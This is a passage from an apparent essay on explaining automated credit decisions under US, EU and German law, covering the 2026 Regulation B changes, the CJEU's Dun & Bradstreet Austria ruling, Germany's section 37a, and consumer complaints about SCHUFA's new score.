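In April 2026, the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy organisation that strongly opposes the changes, lists the section on refusal notices among the parts left untouched in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB's July 2026 instructions to its examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, still include the duty to give specific principal reasons or disclose the right to ask for them.

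One of the changes does affect what applicants can do with those reasons. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could be discriminatory if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender had no adequate business justification. The amended regulation rejects this test. If a notice gives "length of residence" as a reason, and the applicant suspects that this criterion mainly harms people of a particular national origin, they would need to show under the amended rule that the lender intended to discriminate. NCLC says other laws may still help, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, and reports a lawsuit seeking to overturn the amendments.

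Wachter and colleagues hoped that explanations would give people grounds to contest decisions. Whether a fact about a decision provides such grounds depends on the law as well as the explanation. The same notice became less useful for contesting decisions in July 2026, although its wording did not have to change.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

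The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked the company how it had assessed her, it sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. This information made her look very creditworthy, contrary to the assessment that had led to the refusal.

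In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The company provided nothing more, yet the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done its duty. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court drew up a list of what she should receive:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
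- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that she had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data would have received the same value

This would have been close to a complete factual explanation. She could also have seen from the intervals when a change in her data made no difference to a factor's value. The company would also have had to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

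In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Wachter and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that the regulation gave no legally binding right of this kind. The court also held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand the decision from either.

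The objection applies only to complex formulas. An applicant can work through the points-based lender's formula with three multiplications, so a lender with a system that simple might well satisfy the Court by explaining it.

### What the Court suggested

The Court added that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This was a suggestion, one option among others, and the formal ruling doesn't repeat it. Companies can therefore argue under EU law that such counterfactual information is enough, but this judgment doesn't oblige them to provide any.

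The suggestion also covers more than the nearest counterfactual, which is what most search methods return. A company could give a single threshold or a range of values, or explain that no change in a particular feature would have made a difference. The Court did not specify which data to vary, although the choice matters a great deal.

According to the Court, the right is mainly meant to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. As Huang and Grote argue, a person who wants to contest a decision needs different counterfactuals from one who wants a better result next time. Suppose CK would have got the contract with a different address. Knowing this wouldn't help her get the contract, since moving house for a €10 phone contract isn't worthwhile, but it could help her in a complaint by showing that the company had judged her by where she lived.

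Another obvious question was why one calculation made CK look creditworthy while another led to a refusal. A counterfactual that changed her data, such as her age or address, wouldn't have explained why the two calculations disagreed about the same person. The Court held that the company had to explain the difference if the two results did differ. For that, CK needed facts about how the company had produced each result.

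The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that companies can't use trade secrecy as a general reason to tell people nothing. A company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

### Germany's new scoring law

Germany has gone into more detail in section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which applies from 20 November 2026. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), in the official law gazette, records that parliament had passed the legislation by May. The provision appears in the report that a parliamentary committee adopted in April, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).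 Under the committee's text, a company that calculates a score must tell people the following on request, in clear and simple language:

- which of their personal data and which criteria it used
- the relative weights of the categories of criteria and of the individual criteria that influence the score most
- what their particular score means
- which scores it has produced about them, and who received them

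All of this is factual information, and it goes well beyond a US notice. The German rules require weights, while the US rules let a lender name a factor without indicating how much it counted. But a person still can't tell from relative weights alone what to change. Someone who knows that the points-based lender gives late payments a weight of 4, debt 3 and income 2 also needs the units and the pass mark to work out that $15,000 more income would have been enough.

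Section 37a also bans companies from basing a score on a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, bank transactions or sensitive data such as health information. These bans protect even people who never ask for an explanation. They also make some counterfactuals unnecessary, since nobody should have to ask to find out that a different sex or address would have improved their score. A model could still use a permitted feature as a proxy for a banned one, so audits are still needed.

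The committee's text gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score, to present their case and to have a human decide. For one year, the company must keep the information needed for an explanation. This helps anyone who contests a decision months later, when the company may have changed its model.

### Complaints about an open score

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, introduced a new score in March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points, uses twelve criteria and comes with a tool that explains a person's result. This is nearly full factual disclosure. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, which is almost Germany's whole adult population.

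The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) examined complaints made to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports that people could not tell what had lowered their score or how to raise it. Some had written to SCHUFA and received only general information or no reply. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but felt harmed by a score of 695.

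The analysis is qualitative. Advice centres record such cases in detail because they are especially striking, and as vzbv points out, the cases don't show how common the problems are. People who were satisfied had no reason to contact an advice centre. The analysis also doesn't record whether the people who complained had used SCHUFA's tool, so it can't show that the tool failed. It does show what some people still wanted to know after the new score was introduced.

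Many of them wanted to know why their rating had fallen when neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One had moved up under the old system and then dropped sharply a day later under the new one. This person was comparing the new rating with the old one, so they needed an explanation of how the two scoring systems differed. A list of the new criteria would explain only the new score. A counterfactual such as "You would have a higher score if you had kept your old bank account" could mislead them even if it were true under the new system, because they had already changed banks when the old system rated them highly.

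People who asked how to raise their score had a different problem. Several of the criteria they complained about, such as the age of their oldest credit card or how long they have lived at their address, depend on time. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as a risk. He can't have had a credit card for 15 years, so he couldn't act on a counterfactual about one. Other people complained about enquiries from companies, which can lower a score and are outside consumers' control. The most honest advice on criteria like these may be to wait.

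Factual disclosure can help when the data are wrong. One person tried to correct the recorded age of their address, an entry that a counterfactual about bank accounts or credit cards would not have drawn attention to. But SCHUFA would correct it only if they paid for an official certificate of residence, and it didn't tell them where the data had come from.

### When people live for the score

Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score when choosing a bank account or changing providers. One person who regularly compared prices complained of losing points for switching to cheaper contracts. Another thought that changing banks to avoid unnecessary fees should not count against anyone.

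An applicant may gain points by staying with an expensive bank, but this recourse leaves them with less money to repay a loan. In König and colleagues' terms, the change improves their chance of acceptance without improving their prospects of repaying, and may lower them. Long relationships with a bank may still predict repayment across the population, because people with stable finances tend to have them, but that doesn't mean paying higher fees makes someone a more reliable borrower.

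Both forms of explanation can create this pressure, since anyone who learns that switching lowers their score has a reason not to switch. A counterfactual with a figure might increase it. "You would have had 30 more points if you had stayed with your bank" reads almost like an instruction, and it omits what the person would have lost by staying. The complaints can't show whether counterfactuals would have made people feel more or less pressure, because nobody compared the two forms.

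### The missing pass mark

vzbv also asks how people can find out whether their score will affect their chances of getting a loan or a new phone contract. A credit bureau can't answer this alone. Suppose one lender requires 650 points and another requires 750. The man with 695 would get a loan from the first and a refusal from the second, although his data and his score are the same at both. The bureau can explain how it calculated the 695, but the second lender knows why 695 was too low.

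To give the man a useful counterfactual, the bureau would have to work out which changes to his data would add 55 points, and the lender would have to reveal that he needs 750 and confirm that it has no other reason to refuse him. CK faced a similar division between the phone operator and Dun & Bradstreet, and a US applicant may receive one list about a credit score and another about the lender's decision. When one company produces the score and another sets the pass mark, neither may be able to rerun the whole decision with different data. Most methods for finding counterfactuals assume that whoever writes the explanation can do this.
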